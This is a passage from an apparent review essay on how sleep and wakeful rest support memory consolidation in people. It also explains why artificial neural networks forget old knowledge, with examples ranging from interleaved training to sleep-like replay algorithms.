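More recent experiments have been less encouraging. *Targeted memory reactivation during slow-wave sleep vs. sleep stage N2* reports no overall benefit from replaying Dutch vocabulary to sleepers. In *No evidence for a targeted memory reactivation effect* (2025), the sleeping brain responded more strongly to cues from earlier learning than to unfamiliar ones, but cueing did not improve the memory measures.

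Cueing people while they are awake looks no more effective than it did in Hu's analysis. Hoffman, Foley and Tanrıverdi (2025), in *Awake targeted memory reactivation doesn’t work*, taught English speakers Japanese words, then played associated sounds while the participants played Tetris. The sounds impaired memory in the first experiment and made no difference in two others. The game may have interfered with any reactivation, so these results are a poor guide to what cues would do during quiet rest.

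Beitner and Feld's ManyBeds project is repeating Rudoy's experiment on a much larger scale, with more than 600 participants planned across more than 13 laboratories. It was still collecting data in March 2026. Researchers have similar doubts about sleep and emotional memory. *Introducing Many Naps* (2025), which announces another multi-laboratory study, describes the earlier work as badly underpowered and selectively published.

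### Electrical stimulation timed to slow waves

In 2023, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to improve memory by directly changing the sleeping brain's rhythms. The 18 participants had drug-resistant epilepsy, and surgeons had already placed electrodes deep in their brains to find where their seizures started.

In the evening, each patient saw pictures of 25 celebrities, each paired with an animal that the researchers introduced as the celebrity's pet. A few minutes later, and again the next morning, the patient looked at those 25 celebrities mixed with 15 others, said which ones were pet owners, and tried to name each owner's animal. The recognition score was the share of pet owners the patient identified minus the share of other celebrities they mistook for owners. Patients who completed the memory study did this twice with different pictures, once before and after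 an undisturbed night and once before and after a night with stimulation.

On the stimulation night, a computer tracked slow waves in the medial temporal lobe, the region that contains the hippocampus. It timed electrical bursts to the phase of the wave in which neurons are active, and delivered them through another electrode, usually in the prefrontal cortex. The bursts lasted 50 milliseconds and came roughly once every four seconds, in five-minute blocks separated by pauses. In a separate group of patients, the computer delivered identical bursts without timing them to the slow waves.

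Twelve patients provided usable memory results:

| Stimulation | Patients | Recognition compared with the undisturbed night |
|---|---:|---|
| Timed to slow waves, in the prefrontal cortex | 6 | Better in all six |
| Timed to slow waves, elsewhere in the neocortex | 3 | Mixed |
| Not timed to slow waves | 3 | Tended to be worse |

If prefrontal stimulation had no effect, each patient would be equally likely to do better on either night, and all six would do better on the stimulation night only one time in 64. This is reasonable evidence that the stimulation had an effect, but six patients are too few to estimate how large it would be in other people. The evidence that timing matters is weaker, because only three patients with memory results received the badly timed bursts.

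The gain was also narrow. Patients mainly became less likely to mistake the other celebrities for pet owners, but did not reliably get better at remembering which celebrity owned which animal.

The brain recordings fit the idea that coordination between rhythms helps consolidation. Well-timed bursts of stimulation increased sleep spindles, while badly timed ones reduced them. After the well-timed bursts, ripples coincided with slow waves in the neocortex more often, though the number of ripples did not increase. Across all 12 patients, larger immediate increases in spindles tended to accompany larger memory gains, but this correlation was not statistically significant among the nine who received well-timed stimulation.

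### Why sound stimulation lost its effect

Sound can also strengthen slow waves, without surgery. In 2013, Ngo and colleagues played short bursts of noise in time with people's slow oscillations and reported a large improvement in memory for word pairs. Harlow, Jané and colleagues (2023), in *Memory retention following acoustic stimulation in slow-wave sleep*, combined that result with later ones, covering 12 studies and 206 people in total. The effect their model predicted fell from d = 0.99 in 2013 to −0.39 in 2021. This d is closely related to g, and a negative value means that people remembered less with the sounds than without them.

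The average across all the studies was 0.14, too small to distinguish from zero. Harlow and colleagues checked whether differences in participants' ages, the word lists, the timing of the sounds or other factors explained the decline, but none did. A typical study had only about 15 participants, so the early results may have overestimated the effect by chance. In the five studies where researchers asked, 27 of 80 people said they had heard the noise during the night, so they could have guessed which condition they were in.

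Harlow and colleagues found a more basic problem with the memory score. Studies usually subtract the number of word pairs a person recalls before sleep from the number they recall afterwards. The two numbers are almost the same for most people, so the difference contains a lot of random error. The difference had a test-retest reliability of 0.01, where 1 is perfect, so someone who forgot relatively little on one night was no more likely than anyone else to do so on another.

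This complicates advice from Berres, who recommends before-and-after scores because they show larger sleep benefits than a single test after the delay. Such scores may work for comparing group averages but be nearly useless for identifying which individuals consolidated more, as studies relating a person's brain waves to their overnight memory change must do.

Ng, Noh and Spencer pooled 297 effects from 23 studies in *Bayesian meta-analysis reveals the mechanistic role of slow oscillation-spindle coupling* (October 2025). People retained more when their fast spindles occurred at a precise and consistent point in the slow oscillations at the front of the brain. The strength of this relationship varied with age and the type of memory.

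This could explain why making slow waves larger is not enough to improve memory. Harlow and colleagues describe experiments in which sound increased both slow waves and spindles without improving memory. The Los Angeles team suggests that sound may sometimes fail to synchronize hippocampal ripples with the other rhythms, but those experiments had no deep electrodes, so nobody knows whether this happened.

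### Quiet rest while awake

People can also remember more after a short rest while awake. In a typical experiment, they learn words or a story and then spend about ten minutes either resting quietly or doing a demanding task, such as spotting differences between two pictures. Later they take a memory test.

*Effects of wakeful rest on memory consolidation* (2025), a meta-analysis of 37 studies, found that wakeful rest benefits memory (g = 0.448), with a smaller benefit remaining after seven days (g = 0.270). *Should we all just take 10?* (Parra, Zhang and Radvansky, 2026), a meta-analysis of 51 studies, found an overall effect of 0.34, ranging from 1.18 for people with amnesia to 0.57 for healthy older adults and 0.20 for healthy young and middle-aged adults.

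Rest helps people remember even things that are very hard to rehearse, such as routes, so Parra and colleagues consider it unlikely that the benefit comes mainly from people repeating the material to themselves during the break. The result in people with severe amnesia suggests that much of their rapid forgetting comes from what happens after they learn something, and that a new memory can last longer if nothing disturbs it.

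The benefit of wakeful rest is less dependable for healthy younger people. In *Resting States and Memory Consolidation*, Humiston, Tucker and colleagues (2019) repeated an earlier experiment from their laboratory and found no significant effect, although their pooled estimate from ten studies was 0.38. In *Wakeful rest and memory consolidation in an ecologically valid educational setting*, Seban, Šikl and colleagues (2026) asked 161 students to read a text and then spend eight minutes resting, using social media, doing mathematics or reading something else. Rest was no better for memory than the other activities.

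The sleep studies compare a night's sleep with many hours awake, while the rest studies compare a short break with a short task, so these figures don't show that ten minutes of rest is nearly as good as a night's sleep.

### Three explanations for the benefit

Sleep could help memory in at least three ways. It may actively consolidate memories through processes such as replay. It may merely prevent interference, in which waking experience makes a memory harder to retrieve. The third possibility, opportunistic consolidation, is that the brain consolidates memories whenever the hippocampus is free from new learning, as it is during sleep and quiet rest.

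Distinguishing storage from retrieval helps to separate these accounts. If you can't think of a word but recognise it when somebody says it, you had stored the word but failed to retrieve it. Interference should therefore do the most harm in free recall, where people produce the material without help, and the least in recognition tests. Berres and Erdfelder's meta-analysis found this pattern, but it was statistically significant only for words.

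Erdfelder and colleagues looked for the same distinction in their experiment on time of day and in a second experiment with 60 people. Participants first recalled as many word pairs as they could without help, and then received one word from each pair as a cue. Pairs they recalled only with the cue must still have been in memory. In both experiments, people who slept had higher estimates of both storage and retrieval. Protection from interference can explain the better retrieval, but some form of consolidation is needed to explain the better storage.

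Opportunistic consolidation would explain better storage, and the studies of waking rest support it. Parra and colleagues describe an experiment in which patients with mild cognitive impairment had a nine-minute interval after learning. A picture-naming task impaired their memory less when it began after six minutes than when it began immediately or after three, perhaps because the memory had stabilised during the quiet time. Healthy participants showed no such difference.

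It is unclear how free from new input the brain has to be to consolidate memories. Quevedo Pütter and Erdfelder (2025), in *Waking rest during retention facilitates memory consolidation*, had people learn foreign vocabulary and then rest, use social media or learn more vocabulary. People remembered the original words better after resting or using social media than after learning more vocabulary, even though social media is full of new information. Most of the interference may come from learning more of the same kind of material. But other researchers have found that using social media impairs memory compared with rest.

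The evidence for active consolidation comes from effects that depend on what happens during sleep. Berres and Erdfelder found that sleep benefited memory less in experiments that limited slow-wave sleep. Cueing during NREM sleep appears to help the cued memories in particular, even though sleep protects all memories equally from new input. Changing the brain's rhythms may also change how well people remember, as the Los Angeles experiment suggests. Each line of evidence has weaknesses, but neither of the other accounts readily explains all three.

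The active account predicts that the brain will favour memories it has marked as important, for instance because the person studied them harder or expects a test. Berres found little support for this. Expecting a test made no difference to the benefit of sleep, and more intensive study changed the benefit for retrieval but not for storage, where the account had predicted a change.

Berres concludes that active consolidation and protection from interference both contribute. This seems right, but her memory tests can't distinguish active from opportunistic consolidation, since both would improve storage. Direct comparisons of sleep with quiet rest would be more informative. Parra and colleagues cite one comparison that found similar benefits from both. Although replay also occurs during waking rest, they note that spindles are unique to sleep. Sleep probably does something that rest does not,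 but nobody has established how much of the average benefit comes from it.

### What "the human pattern" means

During periods with little new input, especially NREM sleep, people's brains reactivate some of what they recently experienced while awake, along with older memories. Afterwards, people usually remember somewhat more than if they had stayed awake and busy. This also happens outside sleep, and missing a night's sleep does not erase memories of the previous day.

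Sleep may also help people use what they remember. Crowley and colleagues cite studies in which it helped people connect new information with existing knowledge, generalise from examples or discover a hidden rule. The pooled figures for sleep and episodic memory measure how much people retain, so they are little evidence of these benefits.

An artificial network can therefore approximate the human pattern by alternating between taking in new material and reprocessing what it has learned, provided the reprocessing leaves it with better memory or generalisation than it would otherwise have had. It doesn't need to reproduce brain waves or go offline every night. There is no reason to expect a benefit of 0.28, because that number depends on how much people's scores vary. As in the sleep experiments, researchers could test such a network by comparing it with an identical one that learned the same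 material and then used the same amount of computation for something else.

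## Why a network trained only on new facts loses old ones

Someone who misses a night's sleep after learning a list of words forgets a little more of it than usual, but an artificial network trained only on new material can lose nearly everything it learned before. A network with just two weights is enough to show why.

### Two weights and two facts

This network has two inputs and one output. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results:

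output = weight 1 × input 1 + weight 2 × input 2

It has to learn two items:

| Item | Inputs | Correct output |
|---|---|---:|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0 |

The gradient for each weight is the error (the output minus the correct output) multiplied by that weight's input, so a weight whose input is 0 doesn't change.

Suppose a programmer sets both weights to zero and trains the network on A alone. The output starts at 0 and should be 1. Both inputs are 1, so gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount at each step until each is 0.5 and the output is 1.

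The programmer then trains the network on B alone. Its output for B is 0.5 and should be 0. Only weight 1 has an active input, so only that weight changes, falling to 0. The weights are now (0, 0.5). The network's output for B is now correct, but its output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

The network could store both items, since the weights (0, 1) give the correct output for each. Training on one item and then the other didn't reach those weights, but continuing to alternate brings the weights closer to them. If the programmer trains the network on A again, the weights rise to (0.25, 0.75). Training on B again changes them to (0, 0.75), and the answer to A is now 0.75. Each further round of A and then B halves the remaining error, and after ten rounds in total the answer to A is above 0.999.

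The damage came from weight 1, which both items use. A single training step on B changes the answer to A by this amount:

−learning rate × error on B × overlap between A and B

The overlap is the sum of the products of A's and B's matching inputs, which here is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. If the overlap were zero, training on B would not change the network's output for A. Nor would it if the network already had no error on B, which would be the case if the correct output for B were 0.5. New learning harms old knowledge when both use the same weights and the new learning pushes those weights in a different direction.

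### The addition experiment

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how severe this could be in a larger network. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes their experiment. They first taught a network the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it answered all of them correctly, they trained it only on the 17 sums that include a 2, and kept testing it on the old ones.

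| Training on the "twos" | Correct answers on the "ones" |
|---|---:|
| None | 100% |
| 1 to 5 trials | 20% |
| Five more trials | 1% |
| 15 trials | 0% |

McCloskey and Cohen then gave their network a task that psychologists had already given to people. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood had taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then to pair the same syllables with different adjectives. The volunteers gradually forgot some of the first list. According to *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995), the volunteers could still recall more than half of it once they had stopped improving on the second list. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got a single item on the second list right, even though extra inputs indicated which list was being tested.

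McCloskey and Cohen tried changing the number of units, lowering the learning rate, training for longer on the first list and freezing some of the weights. None of these changes kept the network from forgetting the first list as it learned the second. The network could learn both lists when it was trained on them together, which is further evidence that it had enough capacity.

These tests may exaggerate how much the network lost. French explains that the early studies counted an item as forgotten if any output was too far from its correct value. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old items, and found that even a network that seemed to have forgotten everything could often recover quickly. In the two-weight network, for example, weight 2 is still at 0.5 after training on B, so the network is already halfway to the right answer for A. But later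 studies found cases in which relearning was not quick, so some of the loss is real.

Brains may sometimes lose old learning this way too. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. They were no faster at switching back to 40 seconds than they had been at switching to 8, as though the original training had left no trace. Other rats learned both intervals in the same period and could later switch quickly between them. McClelland and colleagues cite an observation they received from the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich that highly repetitive movements made neurons in the sensory cortex respond more and more alike, and the affected limb lost its coordination. Alternating between a variety of exercises could correct this in monkeys and people.

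### Teaching a network about penguins

In the 1990s, researchers tried several ways to reduce the overlap so that each item would use its own weights, and the networks forgot less. But overlap also allows a network to generalise. If robins and canaries share no weights, nothing the network learns about robins can help it with canaries.

McClelland and colleagues demonstrated both sides of this with a network designed by David Rumelhart. Its input is a living thing and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and its output should be everything that completes the sentence, here "grow", "move" and "fly". They trained it on facts about two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish, and about the broader categories these belong to. The weights started at random values, and the network went through the whole set 500 times, with a small weight change after each fact.

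The training data did not directly specify which things were alike. Each living thing produced a pattern of activity across eight units in the network, and at first these patterns had no sensible order. After 25 passes, the pattern for "oak" was closer to "canary" than to "pine". By 200 passes the plants had separated from the animals, and by 500 the trees, flowers, birds and fish had formed separate groups.

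This grouping lets the network answer questions it was not trained on. If the only fact it learns about sparrows is that a sparrow is a bird, and that fact is mixed in with the others during training, it gives "sparrow" a pattern like those for "robin" and "canary". It then correctly answers questions about what a sparrow has and can do when the answer is the same for robins and canaries.

A penguin is harder to learn because it is a bird that swims and can't fly. McClelland and colleagues taught the network about penguins in two ways, at the same learning rate. In focused learning, they trained it on the penguin facts alone. In interleaved learning, they added these facts to the original set and kept training on the full set.

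The network learned about penguins much faster in focused learning, but it began to treat all animals, and to some extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly because fish do swim, but its answers about birds became much worse. In interleaved learning, it needed many more presentations of the penguin but eventually learned the facts with almost no damage to its other answers. Retraining on robins and canaries corrected each small error as it appeared, so the network could adjust its patterns for the other animals and represent the penguin separately.

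The forgetting in focused learning was milder than in McCloskey and Cohen's experiment. Their word pairs were arbitrary, whereas most of what is true of a penguin is also true of other animals.

The learning rate also has to be low so that the network averages over many examples, since any single one is weak evidence about the whole group. Suppose a learner estimates the share of birds that fly, and after each bird moves the estimate some fraction of the way towards 1 if it flies or 0 if it doesn't. If the estimate is 0.9 and the next bird is a penguin, a fraction of 0.01 lowers the estimate to 0.891, while a fraction of 1 lowers it to 0 and erases what every earlier bird contributed. Large steps also cause trouble in networks with several layers, because the best change to one weight depends on the other weights, which are changing at the same time.

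### A fast store that trains a slow one

Slow, mixed training works poorly for remembering a single event, such as where you parked this morning. Animals often have to learn from one experience, and McClelland and colleagues argue that this is why the brain pairs a fast-learning hippocampus with a slow-learning neocortex, an idea McClelland calls complementary learning systems theory.

According to the theory, an experience produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex and changes the synapses there only slightly. The hippocampus receives a compressed version of the pattern and stores it through much larger changes to its own synapses. Few hippocampal neurons are active at once, and each responds to a particular combination of features, so two similar experiences can activate largely different neurons. Each time the hippocampus reactivates the memory, the cortical synapses change a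 little more, until the memory no longer depends on the hippocampus.

This would protect old knowledge only if the neocortex also keeps encountering old material between repetitions of the new memory, as the network does when it learns about the penguin through interleaved learning.

Memories change during consolidation. McClelland and colleagues give the example of someone who watched Neil Armstrong step onto the Moon on television during a party for a grandfather's seventieth birthday. If that person recalls Armstrong's words in many different settings, the neocortex gradually learns the words, because they are what those occasions have in common. The memory of the party may fade from the hippocampus before the neocortex has learned it. The theory can therefore explain why people often remember a fact but forget the occasion on which they learned it.

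The theory is based partly on evidence from people with amnesia. A patient known as HM had much of his hippocampus and the surrounding tissue surgically removed from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he had great difficulty forming new memories. He also lost memories from the weeks and months before the surgery but kept much older ones. In some severe cases of amnesia, the loss of earlier memories reaches back 15 years or more.

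This pattern alone doesn't prove that memories move between stores, because the brain might make two copies of each memory from the start, with the hippocampal copy fading faster. If so, an animal that loses its hippocampus should never do better with an older memory than with a newer one, but in three animal studies it did. In one, Kim and Fanselow gave rats 15 pairings of a tone and a shock, then damaged the hippocampus 1, 7, 14 or 28 days later. Rats operated on after one day showed hardly any fear when they returned to the place where they had been shocked. The longer the delay before the operation, the more fear the rats showed.

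McClelland and colleagues reproduced this rise with a small network that represented the neocortex. Once per simulated day, the network trained on 20 old associations together with a new one that represented the shock. The resulting curve fell within the error bars of the rat data. This shows that interleaved learning could produce such a curve, but it isn't strong evidence that the rats learned this way. The researchers adjusted the learning rate to fit the rat data, and they didn't simulate the hippocampus. They assumed that it supplied the new memory at a constant rate and that the old ones kept coming back.

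Engineers later built a similar arrangement into artificial systems. In Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence*, Dharshan Kumaran describes game-playing networks that store recent play in a memory buffer and train on it in interleaved order. This lets the network learn more from each game and stops one run of similar experiences from dominating the weights. However, the buffer stores exact recordings, which researchers don't claim the hippocampus does.

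### Facts that fit what the network knows

The 1995 theory implies that the neocortex always learns slowly. Experiments that Tse and colleagues published in 2007 and 2011 challenged this. *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013) describes how the team trained rats in an arena with six hidden food sites, each signalled by a different flavour. The rats learned the pairs gradually over 16 sessions. The researchers then replaced two of the pairs with new flavours at new sites close to the old ones, and the rats learned the new pairs in a single session.

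Two days after that session, the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats. These rats couldn't learn any more pairs, but they still remembered both the old and the new sites, so the new memories had become independent of the hippocampus within two days. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats did not learn two new pairs from a single session.

McClelland thought the apparent conflict with his theory might be due to the penguin, because it contradicts what the network knows about birds. He trained Rumelhart's network again and then taught it about either a trout, which swims like the other fish, or a cardinal, which flies like the other birds. With focused learning, the network learned both quickly and with little damage to its other knowledge. Learning about the penguin again took many more presentations and damaged that knowledge considerably.

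The network learns the trout easily because it already has a pattern for fish. It mainly has to connect the trout's own input to that pattern, and it doesn't use those connections for any other animal. To learn that some birds swim and don't fly, the network also has to change weights it uses for the robin and the canary.

The 2011 experiment on rats measured the activity of genes that switch on when synapses change. This activity rose much more in the neocortex when rats learned two new pairs in a familiar arena than when they met six new pairs in an unfamiliar one. Weight changes in McClelland's network were meant to depend on prior knowledge in the same way. He tested this by comparing how the network learned facts about a trout or cardinal with how it learned facts about made-up creatures that mixed the features of plants and animals. It learned the facts about the made-up creatures far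 more slowly. McClelland warned that the network is much simpler than a brain and doesn't reproduce the details of the rats' task.

In their 2016 review, Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland updated complementary learning systems theory to include fast learning in the neocortex when new information fits what it has already learned. Information that doesn't fit has to be learned slowly, interleaved with old information.

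Earlier work on artificial networks supports this. French reports that McRae and Hetherington trained a network on a random sample from a highly regular domain before giving it new items one after another, and catastrophic forgetting disappeared. This is encouraging for anyone retraining a language model, which has already learned from an enormous amount of text. Training on a report about a new species of trout should cause little forgetting. News that a country has changed its prime minister is more likely to cause forgetting, as in the penguin example, because the model has to change an answer it used to get right while keeping its answers about other countries the same.

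### How much to rehearse

Interleaving everything a brain knows with each new memory would take far too long. In 2022, Saxena, Shobe and McNaughton proposed rehearsing mainly the old items that resemble the new one, a method they call similarity-weighted interleaved learning. They found that image-recognition networks trained this way learned a new category about as accurately as with full interleaving, using far fewer old examples.

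In the two-weight network, training on B changes the answer to A in proportion to their overlap, which suggests that an old item with little overlap needs little protection. A network learning about penguins should therefore be retrained often on robins and canaries and only occasionally on oaks. If it had 1,000 categories and only ten resembled the new one, rehearsing those ten would take 1% of the work of rehearsing them all. The rest would still need some rehearsal, since focused training on penguins did some harm even to the network's answers about plants. The method also requires a way to find which old items overlap with the new one inside the network, and these may not be the items a person would consider similar.

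In 2023, Sun and colleagues raised a different problem, that a brain can consolidate too much. Many experiences contain details that won't happen again. If the neocortex learned to reproduce every experience exactly, it would treat coincidences as rules and make worse predictions about new situations, which statisticians call overfitting. Sun and colleagues therefore argue that the brain should consolidate a memory only as far as this improves generalisation, and leave the unpredictable remainder in the hippocampus.

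Suppose you visit a café on three Mondays and find it closed each time because the owner is ill. You may want to remember those visits, but you would be wrong to conclude that cafés close on Mondays. In Sun and colleagues' account, your memories of the visits could stay in your hippocampus indefinitely, whereas in the 1995 theory, the neocortex can absorb even completely arbitrary material if it is repeated often enough. The newer account fits better with the evidence that the hippocampus can stay involved in old memories, though it raises the question of how a brain could tell in advance which details will prove useful.

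### Why the theory does not require sleep

In complementary learning systems theory, sleep is useful because an animal's hippocampus can train the neocortex without competing with input from the outside world. The theory also explains why the sleeping brain would replay old memories along with new ones, and why losing one night of sleep does limited damage, since each night contributes only a small part of this long training process.

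The theory requires interleaving, but sleep is only one possible source of it. McClelland and colleagues point out that old knowledge can also return when an animal meets familiar things again, or when a person thinks or reminisces. Their simulation of the rats would work equally well whether the 20 old associations came back at night or during the day. They raised the possibility that replay in slow-wave sleep might prepare related cortical memories to return in REM sleep, which would mix new memories with old ones.

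The pupil recordings in mice are compatible with interleaving, even though recent and older memories mostly replayed in different parts of a minute-long cycle. In the two-weight example, the network finished training on one item before switching to the other, and it still reached the right weights because it kept returning to both. A brain that returned to old memories every minute could benefit in the same way. A direct test would block the replay of older memories while an animal learned something that conflicted with them. If the theory is right, and nothing else reactivates those memories, the animal should remember them less well.

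People don't always learn best when tasks are interleaved, so a training order that works for a network may not work for a student. In *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, people who learned two visual categorisation tasks were less accurate after interleaved training than after practising each task in a block, while an ordinary network did better with interleaving. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* suggests that the structure of the task matters. People tend to do better with blocks when a short rule governs the answers, and with interleaving when there isn't one. These results don't contradict the theory, because a brain could learn in blocks during the day and mix the memories later.

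The theory doesn't explain why synapses might need to weaken overnight. Interleaved training lowers some weights and raises others depending on the network's errors, so their total can rise or fall.

It also leaves open where the old material comes from once it no longer depends on the hippocampus. Engineers usually keep the original examples. *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks* (Golden, Delanois and colleagues, 2022) objects that this means storing all the old training data indefinitely, which a brain can't do. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* (González, Sokolov and colleagues, 2020) lists two alternatives: training a second network to generate imitations of the old data, or freezing the connections that matter most for old memories. Both restrict what the network can learn or how engineers can build it. A brain has to recover its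 old memories from the same synapses that new learning is changing, before those memories are too damaged to recover.

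## Networks given a sleep phase driven by noise

A network's weights reflect what it has learned, so random activity passing through them tends to settle into learned patterns. A sleep phase driven by noise can therefore reactivate old memories without the original training examples. The earliest proposals of this kind, from 1983, used noise to make a network forget.

### Unlearning false memories

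Crick and Mitchison (1983), in *The function of dream sleep*, proposed that REM sleep clears unwanted patterns of activity from the cortex, which they summarized as "We dream in order to forget." They argued that a network holding too many overlapping memories may make far-fetched associations or respond in the same way to almost any input. Their remedy was to cut the network off from the outside world, stimulate it at random and slightly weaken the synapses that normal learning would strengthen. This would make the patterns that noise easily triggers less likely to return.

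Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer (1983), in *‘Unlearning’ has a stabilizing effect in collective memories*, had arrived at the same procedure independently and tested it in a simple network. Each unit is either +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern of these values across all the units. To store a memory, the program changes the weight between every pair of units:

change in weight = state of one unit × state of the other

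The weight between two units rises by 1 if they are in the same state and falls by 1 if they differ. To recall a memory, the program starts the network from part of the pattern. Each unit is then updated to match the sign of its total input until no unit changes, and the network usually settles on the stored memory most like its starting point.

A network can also settle on patterns it never learned. Suppose it has learned "Walter, white", "Walter, black" and "Harold, grey". If black and white are opposite patterns, their links to Walter cancel out, and the network may settle on "Walter, grey".

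To unlearn, the program starts the network in a random state, lets it settle and applies the learning rule in reverse, at a hundredth of the normal strength. Hopfield and colleagues did this repeatedly with five memories in a network of 32 units. Before unlearning, random starts led to the most accessible memory about three times as often as to the least accessible one. Unlearning reduced this ratio to 1.4. False memories, which are typically less stable than real ones, also came up less often. Too much unlearning would destroy the real memories as well.

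Researchers still study unlearning, for example in *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (2026). But false memories may be partly useful. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), a network of this type can store about 0.14 random memories per unit and can begin to generalise beyond that limit. If so, unlearning them could sometimes remove the beginnings of a useful generalisation.

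### A simulated cortex that sleeps

Unlearning weakens whatever patterns the noise activates. Maxim Bazhenov's group at the University of California, San Diego, uses sleep-like activity to strengthen memories as well. Its most realistic model simulates the voltage of individual neurons in the thalamus and cortex. Changing a few settings that represent the brain's chemical state switches the model from irregular waking activity to spindles or slow oscillations.

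Wei, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Differential roles of sleep spindles and sleep slow oscillations in memory consolidation*, trained this model by stimulating five groups of neurons in the order A-B-C-D-E. They then tested recall by stimulating only A and checking whether the other groups followed. The model recalled the sequence 14% of the time before training, 23% after training and 49% after a subsequent period of simulated NREM sleep. An equal period awake produced no significant gain, even when the researchers made the neurons fire more often. A simulation allows a cleaner comparison than an experiment on people because the sleeping and waking networks can have identical training, with no new experiences interfering.

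González and colleagues used a similar model to test whether sleep could restore a memory that new learning had damaged. The model's synapses follow a version of Hebb's rule that depends on timing. A synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. The researchers taught the network the sequence A-B-C-D-E and then its reverse, E-D-C-B-A, using the same 50 neurons. When B fires just before A, the synapse from A to B weakens, so learning the backward sequence damages the memory of the forward one.

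After 400 seconds of training on the backward sequence, the network recalled the forward sequence no better than it had before learning it. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore stopped this training after 300 seconds, while some of the forward memory remained, and switched the network to slow-wave sleep with no outside input. After sleep, the network recalled both sequences better than it had before.

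Before sleep, many pairs of neurons had strong synapses in both directions, so each pair partly supported both sequences. Sleep weakened one synapse in most of these pairs and strengthened some of the others. The number of pairs with working synapses in both directions fell to about 15% of its level after training. The two sequences still shared many neurons but now relied on different synapses.

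The network replayed short fragments, such as A to B, and fragments of both sequences appeared within the same UP state. But in mice, the hippocampus mostly replays recent and older memories in different parts of a minute-long cycle. The simulation contains no hippocampus, so it can't show whether replaying them at separate times would help.

The researchers also ran versions in which sleep lowered or raised the total strength of the synapses. The sequences separated in both, so this repair doesn't depend on the overall weakening that the synaptic homeostasis hypothesis predicts. Sleep must still come before a memory is completely erased, because replay can't restore it after that. González and colleagues therefore compare their model to learning a motor skill gradually over several days, with sleep repairing the damage from each day's practice.

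### Weights that work for two tasks

Golden and colleagues tested a simpler spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do. It controlled a simulated animal that searched a grid for food. In one task, horizontal pairs of food particles brought a reward and pairs on one diagonal brought a punishment. In the other, vertical pairs brought a reward and pairs on the opposite diagonal brought a punishment. A score of 0.5 meant the animal was choosing at random.

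| Training after the animal had learned the horizontal task | Horizontal task | Vertical task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Vertical task only | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Both tasks, alternating | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Vertical task, alternating with sleep | 0.70 | 0.68 |

During the network's sleep phase, the researchers switched off its visual input and rewards, stimulated its middle layer with random pulses, and let a timing-based rule change the weights. Sleep protected performance on the horizontal task about as well as practising it again did. Sleep's small advantage over alternating the tasks was within the variation between runs.

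The memory of the old task came from the weights rather than the random pulses. The pulses could have carried information about the task, because each unit's pulse rate matched its earlier activity. Golden and colleagues tested this by taking the firing rates from a network that had practised the vertical task and applying them to one that had not. The second network did not learn the task. Giving every unit the same pulse rate also protected old learning about as well as the original method.

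Many sets of weights can perform the same task, and some can perform two tasks, as (0, 1) did in the two-weight network. Golden and colleagues found such weights in their larger network too. Training on the new task alone moved the network far from the weights that worked for the old task. Alternating this training with sleep kept it closer to those weights while it moved towards a set that worked for both tasks.

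Freezing the most important old weights did not achieve this. Freezing 5% of them left the network mediocre at both tasks, while freezing 10% preserved its performance on the old task but prevented it from learning the new one.

### The Sleep Replay Consolidation algorithm

Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, adapted this approach to ordinary networks trained by gradient descent. Their algorithm, Sleep Replay Consolidation, has five steps:

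1. **Train.** The network learns a new task by gradient descent, without any old examples.
2. **Convert the units to spiking.** A normal unit's output can take many values. During sleep, it produces 1 if its accumulated input passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The program also rescales the weights to keep enough units active.
3. **Feed in noise.** The program switches input pixels on and off at random. A pixel that was bright on average in all the earlier training images comes on more often. The program has to store these averages, but no individual images.
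4. **Change the weights.** After each burst of noise, a local Hebbian rule adjusts the weights between layers. "Local" means that each change depends only on the two units that the weight connects. The rule uses no labels and no measure of error.
5. **Convert back.** After many rounds of noise and weight changes, the program removes the rescaling and restores the original units. The network is then ready for use or for another task.

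The rule in step 4 covers three cases:

- If the sending and receiving units both fire, the weight between them rises by a fixed amount.
- If the receiving unit fires and the sending unit is silent, the weight falls by a fixed amount.
- If the receiving unit is silent, the weight stays the same.

Tadros and colleagues taught a small network to tell apart two black-and-white images of 100 pixels each, and then two more. When the old and new images had 14 pixels in common, training on the new pair made the network mistake the old images for new ones. After a sleep phase driven by noise, it identified all four correctly.

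The output units for the old images never fired during sleep, so the weights leading to them did not change. But the weights from pixels found only in the old images to the output units for the new images became negative. An old image then suppressed the wrong answers, so the network chose the right one. In this case, the network recovered a memory purely by weakening its competitors, much as Hopfield's network did by unlearning.

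A larger network did show signs of replay. It learned to recognise the handwritten digits 0 and 1, went through a sleep phase, and then learned 2 and 3. Before the second sleep phase, it labelled every digit as a 2 or a 3. Afterwards, it was 90% accurate across all four digits. Even when the researchers used completely random noise, without the pixel averages, units that responded to particular digits fired more during sleep than randomly chosen units. Sleep also made the network's responses to different digits less alike.

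### Accuracy with and without sleep

Tadros and colleagues then taught networks ten categories of image, two at a time, with a sleep phase after each pair. In another test, a network learned ten digits and then ten types of clothing. Joint training, on all the images at once, shows how well the same network could do without learning in stages.

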